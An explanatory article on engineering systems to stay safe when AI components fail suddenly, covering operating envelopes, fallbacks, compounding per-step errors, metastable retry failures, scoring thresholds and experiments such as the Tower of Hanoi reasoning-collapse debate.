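# Planning for the sudden failure of AI components

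## What does it mean to plan for sudden collapse?

Planning for sudden collapse means assuming that the AI part of a system will work well up to some limit and be useless beyond it, with little in between and perhaps no warning. Engineers then design the rest of the system to stay safe when that happens. The approach borrows from nuclear power, aviation and car-making, where designers have long asked what happens when a part fails outright.

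Suppose a robot delivers parcels along city pavements, using a trained image model to list the people and objects in its camera's pictures. The model finds 98 of every 100 pedestrians in daylight, 97 at dusk, when the light on the pavement has dropped to 10 lux, and 96 at 5 lux. At 4 lux it finds only 5 of every 100. The camera and software still work, and the model still returns a list for every picture, but the list is nearly always empty, which is also what the model returns when the pavement is clear.

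### The terms, applied to the robot

The image model is the *AI component*, the trained model inside a larger system. The *AI-enabled system* consists of the model, the conventional software that drives the motors, the wheels and brakes, the people who can steer the robot remotely, and the procedures they follow. Engineers distinguish the two because a component can fail without the system doing harm. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's nuclear regulator, recommends that assessors consider the entire system before the hazards of the AI component.

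If the model had lost some detections with each step down in light, from 98 to 90 to 80 to 70, engineers would call that *graceful degradation*, a loss of performance roughly in proportion to the change that causes it. The fall from 96 to 5 is a *collapse*, in which a small change in conditions makes the component nearly useless. The *threshold* is the value at which this happens, here somewhere between 5 and 4 lux. For other components, the threshold may be a level of system load or task difficulty.

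Whole systems can also degrade gracefully, which causes some confusion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, uses the phrase for measures such as lowering speed, restricting the workspace or keeping to low-risk tasks. If a delivery robot slows to a crawl when its image model collapses, the system has degraded gracefully even though the model did not, which is a good result for anyone planning for collapse.

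The threshold is a property of the model, but engineers choose the *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which the system may use the component. A cautious team that has found that performance collapses below 5 lux might set the envelope's lower limit at 10 lux. A closely related term in vehicle engineering is the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to drive. Adelard distinguishes an effective region, where specifications and tests support the claim that the AI works, from a safe region, where the system does no harm. The envelope should lie inside both. The two regions can differ. On a fenced path with no people nearby, the robot may be safe in pitch darkness even if the model is useless, and beside a fast road it may be unsafe even if the model works perfectly.

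A *monitor* is a separate check on whether the system may go on using the AI component. On this robot, a light meter could be the monitor, and stop the system from using the image model whenever the reading drops below 10 lux. This case is easy because a cheap instrument can measure light directly. Judging from a picture alone whether the lighting was good enough is much harder, as Adelard points out, and may be beyond current technology.

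The *fallback* is whatever takes over from the model. It could be a simple controller that creeps forward on ultrasonic sensors, a second model, a remote driver, or just the brakes. It must bring the robot to a *safe state*, a condition in which the robot can remain without causing harm, such as standing still at the edge of the pavement. Standing still halfway over a road crossing is not safe, so the fallback must be able to finish the crossing without the image model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes cases where an immediate stop is itself dangerous, such as when a robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object.

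The collapse in the dark is also a *silent failure*, meaning that it gives no error signal and the wrong output looks normal. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran coding agents, which are language models that edit programs with little supervision, five times on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. On 19 of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 submitted a repair all five times, and every one of those repairs failed the project's tests. An operator who checked only whether the runs finished would have missed these failures.

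### Two models that are both right 95% of the time

An average score does not reveal whether a component collapses. For example, two image models might each judge from a picture whether the robot's way is clear. The random-error model is wrong on 5% of pictures, whatever the conditions, and its errors are independent of each other. The daylight model is always wrong in the dark, which accounts for 5% of the conditions the robot meets, and always right otherwise. If engineers test both on pictures that match a year of the robot's work, both score 95%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that two AI agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails at random on any task.

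The difference appears as soon as the robot takes several pictures and goes with the majority. For the random-error model, a majority of three is right with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.857 + 0.135 ≈ 0.993.

For the daylight model the vote changes nothing. By day all three answers are right, and in the dark all three are wrong, unanimously.

| | Random-error model | Daylight model |
|---|---|---|
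| One picture | 95% right | 95% right |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 95% |
| Majority of five | 99.9% | 95% |
| Majority of five, in the dark only | 99.9% | 0% |

Real models fall between these extremes, and a formula in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of majority voting in competition mathematics, covers the ground in between. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two attempts, then N attempts are worth only

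N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The random-error model has ρ = 0, so eight attempts count as eight. The daylight model has ρ = 1, and eight attempts count as one. At ρ = 0.3 eight attempts are worth about 2.6.

Adding a different model helps only if that model works in the dark. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that no method of choosing or voting among several models' answers can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the rate at which all of the models are wrong on the same question. If the robot's backup model learned from the same daytime photographs and fails in the same dark 5% of conditions, β is 0.05 and accuracy cannot exceed 95%, however many such models the robot carries. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause disables both the component and its backup.

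Repeatability is no better as a warning sign. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. The random-error model has p = 0.95 on every task and scores 0.81. The daylight model has p = 1 or p = 0 on each task, so it gets a perfect score of 1. The higher score is partly justified, because an engineer who knows that the daylight model fails in the dark can switch it off then and have a faultless model the rest of the time. This wouldn't work for the random-error model, because nothing marks its bad pictures in advance. But an engineer who doesn't know where the daylight model fails can't switch it off in time, and retrying doesn't help because the model fails every time on those pictures.

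### The planning rule and the factual claim

The planning rule is this: outside the operating envelope, treat the component's output as worthless, and design the rest of the system to cope.

Planning for sudden collapse means treating a component's output as worthless, not just less accurate, outside its design domain. When the light falls below 10 lux, the robot's control software gives the image model no weight at all, rather than lowering its trust from 98% to 60%. The robot also has to stay safe whatever the model returns, whether that is an empty list, a crowd of nonexistent pedestrians or output that flickers between the two. Adelard explains that a component of this kind has no full written specification, and its training data serve as one. Those data seldom include anything from outside the design domain, so the component's behaviour there is "unspecified and unpredictable".

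Coping with the failure is then a job for conventional engineering. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, suggests using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that operators can rely on the wider architecture instead of the AI component. It also advises making sure that a failure of the AI is tolerable or that more robust systems mitigate it. For the delivery company, this means a speed limiter that works without the image model and somewhere to stop on every route. It also means enough remote drivers for the quarter of an hour at dusk when the model fails on every robot in the city at once, which is far more than the company would hire if it planned for scattered failures.

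The planning rule is a design choice, so it can be wise or foolish but not true or false. The claim that AI components do fail suddenly is separate, and experiments can test it. It may hold for one model but not another, or for the same model in fading light but not in rain.

The rule can be wise even where the claim is false, largely because engineers seldom know in advance whether the claim is true of their system. Suppose the team tested the image model at 50, 20 and 10 lux and no lower. Those results would fit a gradual decline in performance below 10 lux and a sudden collapse equally well. Guessing is risky because, as Adelard warns, an AI model's output is often a "poorly behaved function of the inputs", which makes it hard to infer behaviour between tests, let alone beyond the last one.

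The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. If the team plans for a sudden collapse but performance declines gradually, some parcels arrive late on winter evenings. If the team plans for a gradual decline but performance collapses, the robot drives at people its model fails to detect. A system that can do without the model below 10 lux is safe in both cases, whereas one that relies on a weakened model is safe only if the weakening is mild. However, tight limits on when the model is used give up some of its ability to handle inputs that nobody tested, which is much of the reason for using AI. Safety assessors disagree about when this tradeoff is worthwhile.

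The claim can also be true where the rule is unnecessary. Suppose a second model on the robot suggests the order of deliveries and collapses completely during a street festival. The parcels arrive in a poor order, but nobody gets hurt. Adelard allows operators to tolerate such a failure without measures to detect it if wrong output cannot lead to a system-level hazard, though they must still show that the AI is worth having.

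### Drift, model collapse and outages

Slow drift can reduce performance as much as a collapse, but it takes weeks or years. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes. For the robot, data drift might be a new kind of cargo bike on the streets, and concept drift might be a by-law change that bans robots from a type of path they used to share. Regular re-testing finds both. Drift can also cause a collapse by bringing a component to its threshold. If the camera lens slowly hazes over, the pictures darken a little each month until, one evening, the image model collapses at a light level it handled in spring. The light meter still reads 12 lux because it does not look through that lens.

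*Model collapse* is an unrelated phenomenon with a similar name. The term comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. It describes what happens over generations of models when each is trained on material that earlier models generated, not how a finished model performs in conditions such as a dark street. Even within that literature, the term is used loosely. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) counts at least four different phenomena that go by the name, and reports that the effect disappears when AI-generated data accumulate beside real data instead of replacing them.

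A service outage is as sudden as a collapse, but easier to detect. When a server crashes or a request returns an error code, the calling software can immediately register the failure. Engineers have standard remedies, and *design ai to fail*, in the newsletter frontierai, lists switching to another provider and going back to a version of the code that worked. If the robot's camera cable comes loose, the pictures stop and an ordinary timeout can apply the brakes. But when the image model collapses in the dark, its lists keep arriving on time and in the right format, so the timeout never triggers.

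### Who plans this way

Engineers in several fields have reached versions of the rule. Nuclear engineers use the term "cliff edge effect" when a small change in conditions causes a severely worse outcome. In aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) attributes a model's fragility to an inadequate definition of its design domain, much as engineers treat a lack of robustness in conventional airborne software as a defect in the requirements. Designers of driverless vehicles provide a fallback and a "minimum-risk manoeuvre", such as a controlled stop, for when automated driving reaches its limits. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), however, uses studies of controlled degradation to argue against classing a vehicle with a fault as simply operational or not. In software engineering, a writer for the IEEE Computer Society describes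 AI models as "unreliable elements embedded within reliable architectures".

All of them face the same open questions. One is how a trained model's performance can fall suddenly, and whether experiments find sudden or gradual declines. Another is how an assessor can accept a component whose failure rate nobody knows. The practical questions are whether a monitor can detect the decline in time, and whether the fallback, often a person, can then take over.

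## How can performance fall all at once?

Several unrelated mechanisms can make performance fall suddenly, and they look different in test results. Some have a real threshold, while others produce a smooth decline that looks sudden because engineers tested only the flat part of the curve or scored every result as a pass or a fail.

### Long tasks multiply small errors

The delivery robot's image model judges one picture at a time, but many AI components work through chains of steps. A coding agent reads a file, plans a change, makes it and runs the tests, and each step depends on the ones before. The number of dependent steps in a task is its *horizon*, H, and the probability that the component does one step correctly is its *per-step reliability*, r. If steps fail independently of each other, and one wrong step spoils the task, then

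P(success) = rᴴ.

A component that succeeds at each step with probability r = 0.999 completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. At r = 0.99, it completes the task about 37% of the time. A drop of less than one percentage point in the component's reliability removes more than half of the system's successes.

| Steps in the task | r = 0.999 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% |
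| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |

Success falls smoothly across the table, reaching one half after roughly 0.69/(1 − r) steps, which is 69 steps for the worse component and 693 for the better one. The drop looks sudden only to someone who tested a component on five-step tasks and then deployed it on 100-step ones. In 100 trial runs of a five-step task, the better component would fail about once and the worse one about five times, and a hurried tester could put that down to luck.

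*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine language models on four kinds of step-by-step task and compared geometric (the formula above), linear and threshold curves for the decline in performance. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight looked like thresholds, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical task length.

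### Errors that cause more errors

The formula uses the same r for every step. This is inaccurate when an early mistake does no immediate damage but makes later mistakes more likely. For example, a coding agent might record the wrong one of two configuration files as the live one, then work for twenty steps before the error matters.

Suppose an agent with correct notes fails on 0.1% of steps. After each step there is a 1% chance that a wrong fact enters its notes, and because nothing removes it, the agent fails on 5% of steps from then on. This agent completes 97% of ten-step tasks. Compounding that result gives an expected success rate of about 75% at 100 steps, but the true figure is 41%, because the chance of failing at the next step, among runs still going, rises from 0.1% towards 1.1%. The success rate therefore falls slowly at first and then faster, so short tests overestimate success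 on long tasks even after allowing for compounding.

Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from their first error, which tended to come about a third of the way through a run, and that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Those averages alone don't prove that the curve is steeper than rᴴ, because if the first error makes every later step wrong, late steps will look worse even when the chance of a first error stays constant. Comparing two task lengths gives stronger evidence. On a task that required following a hidden chain of links, the open model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of eight-step runs. Compounding would give a success rate of 0.87² ≈ 76% at sixteen steps, but the model succeeded in only 13% of those runs.

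In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) similarly attribute steep declines to correlated errors, which arise because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But correlation steepens the curve only if the confusion sets in during the task. If one task in ten is impossible from the start and the other nine are trivial, the errors are very strongly correlated, but success stays at 90% however long the tasks get.

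### Running out of room

A component can keep track of only a limited amount of information. For a language model, the limit is its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent with a 100,000-token window might start with 4,000 tokens of instructions and add 2,000 tokens at each step, with the surrounding software dropping the oldest text when the window is full. The agent has all its instructions for 48 steps. At step 49 it begins to lose them, and if the first line was "never delete customer records", it now works without that rule.

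This mechanism predicts a true threshold. Performance at step 47 gives no warning of the drop at step 49, and the drop would be just as sharp if engineers had tested every length in between. Averaging across runs can hide the threshold. If runs fill the window at different points between 30 and 70 steps, the average success rate declines gradually over that range, even though each run fails suddenly.

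In what Khanal and colleagues call a "meltdown", an agent that had been making coherent progress loses track and starts repeating the same tool calls, contradicting its earlier findings or inventing results. They associate meltdowns with long tasks that fill the context window. Among the ten open models they tested, the strongest melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to those models' more ambitious plans.

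Too much text is probably not the whole explanation, because Mittal found that agents did worse with less of it. Given the same operations over the same number of turns, agents' odds of success halved with each doubling of the task's length when their history was shortened, and fell by about a third when they had the full history. Shortening the history also discards the agent's record of its own earlier reasoning, so the result fits a capacity limit if agents run out of information they need and not simply out of space. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a memory of earlier events, but on long tasks it either hurt performance or made no difference for all ten models.

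The size of the network also sets a limit. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks similar to language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they were perfect at the lengths they had trained on. Highly successful networks appeared abruptly once there were three layers. An operator who replaces a model with a smaller, cheaper one could cross a similar limit and not notice until the new model receives an unfamiliar input.

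### Inputs unlike the training data

Above that minimum size, how well Zhao and colleagues' networks did 40-digit sums depended on chance. The researchers trained hundreds of copies, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that did the longer sums well and a group that did them badly, with few in between. Both behaviours were consistent with the training data, so the data did not determine which one a given copy would learn.

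A second experiment found the same split in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, randomly reset the upper layers of each, and continued training them on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. One group of copies scored near zero because they could not produce a valid multiple-choice answer, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Every copy of a model three times larger scored around 25% or better.

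Separately trained copies of a model can respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. One may keep working, another may weaken gradually and a third may collapse. The average over many copies often changes smoothly because the share of good copies shifts slowly, but a delivery company runs only one copy, which may fail suddenly. A threshold measured on last year's image model may therefore not hold for this year's, even if both were trained on the same pictures. The evidence comes from small networks, since training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much.

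### Voting makes the edge sharper

Majority voting made the random-error model in the previous section more reliable because most of its votes were right. It also turns a gradual decline in the accuracy of individual votes into a steep decline in the accuracy of the majority answer.

Take N voters, each right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a particular set of k voters is right and the rest are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, and the number of such sets is the binomial coefficient C(N, k). With 101 voters a majority needs at least 51, so

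P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101.

If p = 0.6, the expected number of right answers out of 101 is 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer answers are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2% of the time. By symmetry, if p = 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

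| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The curve remains smooth, but its steep part narrows in proportion to 1/√N. With 1,001 voters, the panel falls from about 98% to 2% while each voter slips from about 53% to 47%. The upper rows matter as much to an operator as the steep part, because a panel of 101 stays above 99.9% while its individual voters decline from 95% to 70%. Anyone who watches only the panel's answers sees almost no decline.

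Real voters are rarely independent. By the formula for effective votes in the previous section, an average error correlation of 0.05 reduces 101 voters to 17 effective votes, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces them to about three. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, hardly better than one voter. In a 2024 benchmark that Khanal and colleagues cite, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks on a single try and had a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight tries. Independent tries would have given 0.61⁸ ≈ 2%. The successes and failures clustered on particular tasks, so extra votes would have helped less than the binomial table suggests.

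How suddenly a majority vote fails depends on what the voters have in common. If they all find the same pictures confusing, the panel's accuracy falls less sharply, because voting was adding less to it. If they make independent mistakes on individual pictures, but fading light lowers every voter's accuracy at once, they all fall below 50% together and the panel's accuracy collapses. Choosing models that fail at different light levels doesn't prevent a sudden failure. If five models start returning empty lists at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 lux, the majority still goes wrong at 6 lux, when the third model fails. But the models begin to disagree at 10 lux, which gives some warning.

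Redundant parts can also disable each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. Three copies of a program, designed to run independently in separate zones, kept the database service's network addresses up to date. One copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which removed every address for the service and left the records in a state that no copy could repair.

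### Feedback that keeps a service down

Amazon's engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but part of the cloud stayed broken. A separate program had to renew its connection, called a lease, with every physical server in the region. With so many servers, leases timed out before the program could finish renewing them, and every timeout added another renewal to the queue. The program made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and began restarting its machines at 4:14 a.m. It recovered at 5:28 a.m., three hours after they had removed the original cause.

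Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A *metastable failure* needs a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, and a sustaining effect, which is a loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. In a favourable blog post about the paper, Brooker (2021) objected that control engineers and operations researchers had long known about such problems.

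Retries are the most common loop. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a service that can handle 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief slowdown makes answers late, so clients send their requests again and the load doubles to 560. Every answer is then late, which causes more retries. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and found that retries sustained more than half of them. The outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours.

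Performance can fall all at once even when every part of a system is behaving sensibly. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to parts that overload one another as each tries to restore normal service. They simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step, with a normal load of 30 and clients that retry every four steps. After a small surge, the server caught up. After a larger one, the backlog kept growing even though the load had returned to 30, partly because the server was processing repeats of requests it had already answered. In their analysis, making clients wait longer between retries, or serving original requests before repeats, prevents the failure.

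Language models are vulnerable to sudden drops in performance because each answer takes a lot of computing time. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran three open models on vLLM, a widely used server program, with requests arriving at 60% of the server's capacity. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times. If every attempt times out, each request becomes four, and the load is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times the server's capacity.

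They then raised the request rate for 107 seconds. At 1.5 times capacity, the surge left a backlog of 0.5 × 107 ≈ 54 seconds of work, well under the 120-second limit, and all three models recovered. At twice capacity, the backlog was 107 seconds, close to the limit, and one of the three models failed to recover. At 2.7 times capacity, it was 1.7 × 107 ≈ 182 seconds, and none recovered in the 12 minutes that followed. With retries turned off, every model recovered from every surge. A load test at a steady 60% would never find this threshold, because it depends on the size of a temporary surge.

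Telling the server to drop requests whose senders had stopped waiting did not restore service in these experiments, because a typical retry reached the front of the queue less than half a second before its own time limit ran out. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same request restored service, and every request got an answer, though some answers were late. Zhang and Wang used artificial prompts on a single type of processor, so the exact figures would differ elsewhere.

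In a metastable failure, performance collapses suddenly and recovers only when load falls well below the level the system previously handled. The server ran without trouble at 60% of capacity, but once every request was timing out four times, requests would have had to drop below 25% of capacity for it to catch up. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) extends the idea to chains of AI components in which unchecked output comes back as new work. If each unchecked item produces one or more further items on average, the system supplies its own load, so reducing incoming work cannot end the collapse and operators must check the output or reset the system. The argument is mainly theoretical, and van Rooyen deliberately built the feedback loop into the accompanying experiment.

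Operators often accept the risk of a sudden drop in performance to save money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that handles 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests from stored copies, the system can serve 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

### When the scoring makes the edge

A small decline in a model's scores can cause a sudden drop in its output when software applies a fixed cutoff. Suppose the robot's image model gives each possible pedestrian a score between 0 and 1, and the software lists everyone who scores above 0.5. Real pedestrians score 0.55 on average at 5 lux and 0.45 at 4 lux. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, the software lists 95% of pedestrians at 5 lux and 5% at 4 lux. With a standard deviation of 0.15, detection would fall only from 63% to 37%. *From Approximation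 to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous hidden score, τ is the cutoff and A is the reported ability.

The best-known version of this argument is about models improving. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lacked and that appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method created the jumps. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, the compounding formula again gives an accuracy of about pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting one token right. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic became smooth improvements. On a large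 collection of benchmark tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

A later case shows how compounding and scoring can work together. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero until training computation reached a certain level, then rose sharply. Results from the smaller models accurately predicted how well the larger ones would do on every intermediate step but not on the last, which for one set of problems was simple division. The paper suggests that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

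Other researchers have since found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and tracked their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On four hard benchmarks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. On the two benchmarks made up of exam questions, the same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer. A second continuous measure began to improve earlier, but they argue that this need not mean progress on the task. Zhao and colleagues' two groups of copies also remained distinct under a continuous score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of models, concludes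 that scoring explains some of the reported jumps but not all. All of this evidence concerns abilities that appear as models grow or train, so it applies only by analogy to a finished model whose conditions get worse.

The argument about scoring matters less to a system designer when the real task is all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with four of its five digits right still sends the wrong amount. The robot steers by its list of pedestrians, and a person who scores 0.49 is left off that list just like one who scores 0.01. In these cases the pass-or-fail score measures what the system delivers, so a sudden drop in the score is a sudden drop in the system's performance. A continuous score is still worth recording, because a drift in pedestrians' scores from 0.70 to 0.60 to 0.55 shows that they are nearing the cutoff while the list is still almost complete.

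## Do experiments show cliffs or slopes?

Experiments have found both cliffs and slopes. In a few controlled tests, success falls from perfect to zero over a modest rise in difficulty. Larger surveys mostly find gentler declines, and a constant error rate per step would explain many of them. Researchers can easily mistake a smooth decline for a cliff if they test only a few widely spaced settings, or a cliff for a slope if they average over many tasks that fail at different points.

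Most of the language models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable. The results are therefore a poor guide to where today's models fail, but a somewhat better guide to whether they fail suddenly or gradually.

### Puzzles of rising size

The best-known evidence for cliffs comes from Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. It tested language models on four puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved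 swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to zero or close to it beyond a size that differed from model to model. The reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They solved larger puzzles than matched models that answer directly, but their accuracy also reached zero. Near that point they began to write less working, although they were well short of their output limit.

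A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi starts to collapse at seven or eight disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, barely changed the size at which they failed on either the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

### Was the test to blame?

Critics replied within weeks that the experiment had created the cliff. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, argued that the scoring program could not distinguish bad reasoning from running out of room to write, and that some of the puzzles were impossible. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, added that the researchers had banned the models from writing and running code.

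The objection that the models ran out of room to write their answers is correct only for very large puzzles. Khan and colleagues estimate that a model needs about eight tokens to write one move. Thirteen disks take 8,191 moves, or about 65,500 tokens, which is more than the models' limit of 64,000. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,000 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse at that size, even if the model first spends 20,000 tokens on its working. The Apple team dropped puzzles of more than 12 disks from the revised paper and noted that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of the 255.

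*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position reached. Over ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, success still fell as disks were added, and the model struggled from about eight. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, struggling from four disks. Most of the pairs made no illegal moves but kept moving disks back and forth endlessly.

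The objection about impossible puzzles was also correct. The original experiment included River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, which have no solution when the boat seats three. The Apple team withdrew the larger cases but noted that most of its models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then ran only solvable cases, with two to 100 pairs and ten attempts each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst on four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The results therefore did not look like a cliff in puzzle size. A tester who raised the number of pairs would have reported a collapse at around five with a three-seat boat and no limit with a four-seat boat.

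The most striking result in favour of tools comes from Khan and colleagues. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed every non-trivial case they gave it and sometimes declared solvable puzzles logically impossible. When it could run code, it solved a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, after its simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. But that puzzle is probably easier than one with five pairs and three seats, so the result does not prove that the model went far past its earlier limit. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without a reasoning stage, produced an invalid solution with the same tools. Khan and colleagues describe individual conversations and give no success rates.

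The Apple team defended testing without tools by saying that it wanted to study reasoning, and that a program printing the moves would reveal nothing about reasoning. But for a system designer whose deployed component can run code, a test without code does not measure the component as deployed.

### What a constant error rate predicts

The remaining rival explanation is that a small, constant chance of error on each move compounds. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model that gets 99.99% of moves right would finish a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. Compounding affects the shape of the curve more than that example suggests, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.7% of moves right would do as follows.

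| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 83% |
| 7 | 127 | 68% |
| 8 | 255 | 46% |
| 9 | 511 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.2% |

Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse between seven and ten disks, although the formula contains no threshold. DeepSeek-R1's results are consistent with the formula. In the revised paper, the model solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Compounding from 18.2% gives about 3% at nine disks, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts.

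The Apple team tested whether the failures came from random sampling, the element of chance in how a language model normally chooses each token. With sampling turned off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. Random sampling was therefore not the cause, but the result does not rule out compounding errors, because a model that always picks its most probable token can still get one move in 300 wrong.

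The position of the first mistake is better evidence that the error rate per move was not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 on the 12-disk one. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same move in both, so the model's error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzle. The same model solved nearly every five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. The Apple team suggests that River Crossing examples may be rarer in the training data.

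### Losing track of a simulated world

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026) makes a stronger case for a real cliff. Song and Cai built three simulated worlds in which an agent has to keep track of what is where. In the first, it moves objects between rooms and containers; in the second, it finds a route through locked doors using keys and switches; in the third, it runs a chain of software tools, each of which needs the output of earlier ones. The simulator records the true state of the world after every action, and the agent keeps its own written record, so they could compare the two step by step.

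One experiment varied the number of things the agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and the number of conditions that each action depended on (1, 2, 4 or 6). Each of the 16 combinations had 100 runs of up to 40 steps. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model from 2025. In the object-moving world, it succeeded in every run with 5 things to track, in some of the runs with 10, and in none with 20 or more.

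Compounding alone does not easily explain that. If all 40 steps have to be right, a success rate above 97%, which is roughly what 100 successes in 100 runs establish, requires an error rate below 0.08% per step. A success rate below 3%, from no successes in 100 runs, implies an error rate above 8% per step. The error rate would have to rise about a hundredfold while the number of things to track rose fourfold. The assumption is strict, since an agent can sometimes recover from a wrong step, but the gap is wide enough that a gentle rise in errors is an unlikely explanation.

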